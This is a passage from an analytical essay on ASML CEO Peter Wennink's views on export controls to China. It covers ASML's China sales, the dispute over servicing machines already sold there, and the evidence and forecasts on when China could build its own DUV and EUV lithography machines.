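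The order book supports much of this. Chinese firms had about €6 billion of orders outstanding in January 2023, close to what ASML sold them that year. But in October, Wennink said China's share of the backlog was still around 20 per cent, which would be about €7 billion of the €35 billion total. ASML had sold China roughly €2.4 billion of machines in the third quarter alone, so new orders must have replaced much of what it delivered.

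The orders were old, but Chinese chipmakers could still have placed them to stockpile machines. In July 2022 the press had reported the American campaign against DUV sales, so a Chinese chipmaker that ordered machines later that year had good reason to hurry. Dassen explained how ASML was able to deliver so many machines, but not why its customers wanted them so soon.

After the deadline passed, ASML's machine sales to China fell only from €2.2 billion in the last quarter of 2023 to €1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2024 (Koc, 2024, *Dutch semiconductor giant ASML blames ‘transition year’ as high-end chip demand slumps*, Bloomberg). This suggests that the deadline was not the only reason for the rush. China still accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales, partly because demand elsewhere was weak. Most Chinese purchases were evidently of models that ASML could still ship. Some buyers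 may have feared that those models would be restricted next, but Dassen put the demand down to China's need for mature chips.

### "Not material"

ASML expected the new rules to cost it 10 to 15 per cent of its China sales. According to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China*, Dassen said in January 2024 that ASML would get no licences to send China the NXT:2000i or anything newer, and that a handful of plants there would also be unable to get the NXT:1970i and 1980i.

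Wennink said the percentage referred to China sales in 2023, so the loss would be between €0.6 billion and €1 billion a year. Even if ASML found no other buyers, it would lose less than 4 per cent of its total 2023 sales of €27.6 billion.

ASML opposed the controls while reassuring investors. In five statements between January 2023 and January 2024, it said that it expected no material effect on its forecast for 2023. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) adds that the company based its longer-term scenarios mainly on worldwide demand, not on where customers were. ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) says that the company expected the regional split of its sales to change, but not its long-term outlook.

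Wennink reasoned in January 2024 that Chinese companies unable to make advanced chips would buy them from Korea, Taiwan or the United States, and that chipmakers there would need ASML's machines. "What we don't sell to China, we'll sell somewhere else," he said. However, Dassen had warned in October 2023 that selling China fewer high-end immersion machines could reduce ASML's profit margin, and replacement sales might come later than the lost ones.

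Wennink's statements to investors were consistent with his criticism of export controls. The statements concerned the rules as adopted, while he was mostly arguing against wider ones, and controls could harm Chinese customers or the supply of mature chips without affecting ASML's accounts. Still, his reasoning weakens the complaint that ASML had made a large sacrifice, because if other customers bought the machines, the burden fell mainly on the Chinese buyers.

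### Wennink's last results and the servicing dispute

At his last annual press conference, on 24 January 2024, Wennink was more accommodating than he had been in 2022. He called export controls for national security "very valid" and "pretty normal", but objected to extending them to machines for mature and "mid-critical" chips, those between mature and advanced. He said that limiting those machines would be an economic decision and that governments should "absolutely keep that open". He pointed out that an electric car needs only a handful of very advanced chips but hundreds of mature ones.

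Many governments would accept that distinction, but the NXT:1980Di can be used for both kinds of production. A government that wants to stop only one has to monitor the factory or risk blocking the other.

By April the United States was pressing the Dutch to restrict servicing of machines that ASML had already sold to China, as The Next Web's *US-China chip war further entangles Dutch semiconductor giant ASML* (2024) reported. Export limits leave existing machines in place, but the machines need maintenance and spare parts to keep working. Servicing brought in about 20 per cent of ASML's worldwide revenue, according to Reuters (2024). Reuters expected a restriction to have a minor effect on the company at first, and said Chinese chipmakers would have a strong reason to look for alternatives.

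An analyst asked Wennink about this on 17 April, during his last quarterly call. He replied that nothing currently prevented ASML from servicing its machines in China, according to the *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) published by Equibles. He said ASML was giving the two governments information about the size and type of its services there, but the decision was theirs because it concerned national security. He did not argue against a ban. He left ASML a week later, on the day of the annual shareholders' meeting.

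Wennink could have argued on security grounds for letting ASML's engineers keep visiting Chinese plants, because without those visits Western governments might know less about what the plants were making. The Commerce Department had cited suppliers' on-site staff when it answered the warning about equipment moving within China. But the engineers also help the plants produce more chips, and a government that wants to slow advanced production may think the information is not worth that help.

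In July, after his retirement, Wennink said the chip dispute could last for decades (Reuters, *Former ASML CEO says US-China chip fight will continue*, 2024). On 29 August, van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*, relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Dutch government would restrict servicing of the most advanced immersion machines. It would reportedly do so by letting ASML's licences for maintenance and spare parts expire at the end of the year. This would not need a new law, because the 2023 regulation already covered parts and technology.

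On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own export licence requirement to the NXT:1970i and 1980i machines. Under the exception in the American rule, ASML would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export them, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

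## The warning that China would build its own machines

Wennink also predicted that Chinese companies would eventually build their own machines if they could not buy ASML's. He said this in two interviews in 2023, one just before the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports and one just after the Dutch rules took effect.

### The two interviews

On 25 January Wennink told Bloomberg that Chinese chipmakers wanted foreign machines because they had to compete with foreign rivals, and that they would develop their own if they could not get them. "That will take time, but ultimately they will get there," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *U.S. Sanctions Push China to Create Own Chip Tech* (2023). He saw no natural obstacle to their success, since "the laws of physics in China are the same as here," and he expected that more pressure would make them try harder.

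He returned to the subject on Nieuwsuur in early September, a few days after Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, its phone with the 7-nanometre SMIC chip. Liang and Lin, in *ASML CEO warns against 'compelling China to be innovative'*, date the appearance to the evening of 4 September, while IO+'s *ASML’s CEO warns for impact of migration restriction and isolating China* (2023) implies 5 September.

Wennink called it "hopeless" to isolate China completely, according to Asia Financial's *Threat of More Chip Curbs Spurs Warnings on China Innovation*. He said that there were 1.4 billion Chinese, many of them smart, and that "you force them to become very innovative." He gave electric cars as an example of how fast China could move. But Chinese carmakers caught up without an export ban, so the example is better evidence of Chinese ability than of the effect of export controls.

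Wennink thought an export ban would help Chinese toolmakers by making Chinese chipmakers buy from them. Chipmakers buy the best machines they can get, which are ASML's, so local toolmakers sell very little. The toolmakers also have few chances to improve, because many faults appear only when a factory runs a machine on real wafers for months. Under a ban, chipmakers would have to order locally, and the state would have a stronger reason to pay for development. With the orders, money and factory data, the toolmakers would improve each new model until they caught up.

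*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a Chinese chip executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a Chinese-made lithography machine in its factory. At TSMC, by contrast, the director responsible for EUV described his company and ASML as "one team".

The prediction will come true only if the controls increase Chinese effort and that effort succeeds. Even then, the controls would not necessarily have failed, because a government may only want to slow China down.

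### Huawei's phone chip

Liang and Lin linked the Mate 60 Pro to Wennink's warning. They wrote that its chip should surprise no one, because the restrictions were pushing China to redouble its efforts.

The chip is weak evidence for that, because SMIC printed it on ASML's immersion machines, using multi-patterning. SMIC had become good at using imported machines, which is a different skill from building them. The policy journal American Affairs describes SMIC as pushing ASML's machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields (the yield is the share of chips that work).

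The Dutch rules don't explain the chip, because the phone was on sale before they took effect. The refusal since 2019 to sell China EUV machines may have encouraged SMIC to work harder on multi-patterning. But SMIC might have done so anyway, since TSMC chose the same method for its first 7-nanometre chips even though it could buy EUV machines.

### Whether the controls increased Chinese effort

China began trying to build its own lithography machines long before the export controls, and had been trying for two decades when Wennink spoke to Bloomberg. In 2002 a state programme assigned a new company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), to build a dry DUV machine. SMEE fell well short of that goal, and the state started another programme in 2008. The industrial plan Made in China 2025, published in 2015, set domestic EUV machines as a goal.

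China's chip spending did not rise steadily as export controls tightened. Bloomberg's report of the January interview also mentioned that China was pausing costly chip subsidies, but by September Asia Financial was reporting a plan to put $40 billion into the industry. The latest phase of China's national chip fund has $48 billion to invest, with lithography as an explicit target.

The controls had a clearer effect on who organised the work. American controls cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories in September 2020, and it began to support Chinese toolmakers. One of them, SiCarrier, dates from 2021. Its affiliate Yuliangsheng, which makes lithography machines, apparently dates from 2022. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. But *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that Huawei invests across the lithography supply chain and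 helps the suppliers get their machines into Chinese factories. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, called this a "project management role". Huawei thus became the organiser that Chinese lithography had lacked, much as Wennink's argument would predict.

Chinese factories have also changed what they buy. The memory maker YMTC got about half its equipment from American suppliers before the restrictions of 2022 and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Sales have jumped at Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools as chipmakers respond to the controls. Local suppliers had usable products in those fields, but not in lithography.

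Studies of earlier American controls give mixed results. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues examined a 2007 rule on exports with possible military uses. Washington first targeted 77 product categories and then dropped 18, so the economists could compare Chinese firms that relied on the restricted products with firms that relied on the dropped ones. The affected firms increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patenting by 41.3 per cent.

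In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) used data from 2015 to 2022 to study Chinese companies on the Entity List, an American list of firms that suppliers need a licence to sell to. They found that being listed did not increase a company's research spending.

The 2007 study supports Wennink's claim about increased effort, though more patents need not lead to a working lithography machine. Hayakawa and Yang's result is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because their data end just as the October 2022 rule began and they studied the sanctioned companies themselves. On Wennink's account, much of the extra effort would come from the local suppliers that gained those companies' orders.

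### Chinese immersion machines

SMEE's record gives reason to distrust announcements. It built a prototype of a dry 193-nanometre machine in 2011 but has not sold any commercially since. In September 2023 Asia Financial reported that SMEE would deliver China's first machine for 28-nanometre chips later that year. In December an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had succeeded, then quickly deleted the post. The AI Futures Project judged that SMEE was still years from a viable commercial machine of this kind.

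Yuliangsheng has moved faster. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28-nanometre immersion machine, with mass production planned for 2027 at the earliest. This was a change from 2023, when chipmakers would not risk using Chinese machines.

In July 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, identified the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology as the manufacturer of China's first production immersion machines. Two state shareholders had set it up in August 2023 with registered capital of seven billion yuan, and it has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The plan was to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported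 that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that testing in factories had begun.

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five machines with ASML's 130 a year. Reuters' source said that Aishengna's machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan similarly said that chipmakers need a machine to keep its overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

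The leading Chinese design, Yuliangsheng's, uses projection lenses from Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics, according to the Financial Times. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is right, China still has to find a way to make the lenses itself or keep getting them through channels that Western governments could try to close.

ASML's sales figures do not yet show Chinese machines replacing its own. China's share of its machine sales fell from 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 14 per cent in the second, and TrendForce attributes the fall partly to Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. But the handful of Chinese machines on trial cannot have replaced many of ASML's. The export rules, the machines Chinese factories had already stockpiled and growth in other markets are more likely causes.

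### Chinese EUV machines

EUV is further off. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said the machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. Former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's technology, using parts from older ASML machines and second-hand markets. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. Its main weakness is the optics, because the researchers have struggled to get optics comparable to Zeiss's.

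The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Commercial production could take much longer. ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips followed in 2019.

In June 2026, American officials told ASML they believed one of its EUV machines might be operating in China. ASML denied this, and the officials made no evidence public (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

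Chinese companies became more open about their EUV plans that autumn. Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype light source and promised a commercial version within three to five years. It said 90 per cent of the components were Chinese.

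According to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), the light source is only one part of an EUV machine, and its reported performance was far below what commercial production requires. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were useless. Wennink makes the same argument, so people who find it convincing should be careful about accepting Chinese prototypes as evidence for it.

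### How long it might take

The AI Futures Project based its forecast on how long ASML and its customers had taken to bring the technology into commercial use. One method starts from the date China began and adds the time the world industry took to get from early development to commercial use. The other matches China's latest prototype to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML's technology took from that point.

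For immersion, the group compared Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a machine capable of 7-nanometre production eight years later, in 2015, and TSMC began commercial production in 2018. The same intervals would put a comparable Chinese machine in 2033 and commercial production in 2036. For EUV, the group treated the Shenzhen prototype as roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's first 5-nanometre production.

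| Chinese machines in large-scale commercial use | From the industry's history | From the latest prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, for 7-nanometre chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, for 5-nanometre chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These are starting points based on one company's history. China could move faster because it knows which approach worked. ASML tried xenon before settling on tin for its EUV light source, and China can skip that step. Chinese engineers can also take ASML machines apart, and they have AI tools that ASML did not have in the 2010s. But ASML could rely on suppliers that already led the world, and one weak component can hold up a whole machine. Chinese companies supply less than 1 per cent of the light-sensitive coatings even for DUV machines.

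Other forecasters are more optimistic about China's DUV machines. According to TrendForce, UBS expects high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years but thinks EUV machines are unlikely within a decade. UBS's DUV estimate is closer to the AI Futures Project's than it looks, because China could be producing 28-nanometre machines in volume by 2030 and still need years to reach the overlay that 7-nanometre chips require. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV ones by 2030.

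None of these forecasters expects China to fail for good. Wennink was probably right that China would eventually build its own machines, but he gave no date, so his prediction is hard to prove wrong.

### Delay as the aim

According to Reuters, the American controls were meant to keep China at least a generation behind in chipmaking. To do that, they only have to work for as long as the lead matters. The AI Futures Project considers lithography a crucial bottleneck for China's AI chips, so even a delay of a few years could affect how much computing power Chinese AI companies have. Wennink had conceded in January 2023 that China would need time to catch up.

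There is good evidence that the controls have delayed China. Three people told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed the country's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Two of them had inside knowledge of the EUV project and no obvious reason to make American policy look good.

China's chips are further evidence of this. Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip appeared about five years after TSMC began making chips of that class. By mid-2026, 7 nanometres was still China's most advanced process in production. SMIC had tried to make 5-nanometre chips, apparently without a viable yield. TSMC had been making them since 2020 and had moved on to 2 nanometres. The gap had therefore grown to at least six years, and a likely reason is that China lacked the EUV machines TSMC used to make its 5-nanometre chips.

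Nobody knows how much of the gap the controls caused, because there is no China with free access to ASML's machines to compare against. SMIC is younger and far smaller than TSMC and might have fallen behind anyway. Wennink's claim is also uncertain, since Beijing might have funded something like Aishengna without foreign pressure. Liu and colleagues could compare firms affected by the 2007 rule with firms that weren't, but the campaign since 2022 involves the whole Chinese chip industry, so there is no comparable unaffected group.

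Once Chinese factories have a domestic supplier, Western governments lose much of their power to restrict them further, for example by ending the servicing of foreign machines. The controls have also hurt American companies. The think tank CEPA cites a New York Federal Reserve analysis that found US firms lost $130 billion in market value. Wennink's broader warning that the controls would harm innovation has less support so far. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports a study that found no such effect from the recent American chip controls.

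The trade-off is sharpest for older immersion machines such as the NXT:1980Di. As long as a Chinese factory can buy one, it has little reason to risk its production on a machine from Aishengna. Continued sales deprive Chinese toolmakers of customers, which is the best argument for keeping older models on the market, as Wennink wanted. But each machine also lets China make more chips now, and Chinese engineers can study it. According to Reuters, a team of about 100 recent graduates is reverse-engineering parts from both DUV and EUV machines. The MATCH Act would block further sales of the NXT:1980Di. That would leave most of the Chinese market to Chinese toolmakers, probably some years before they could supply it.
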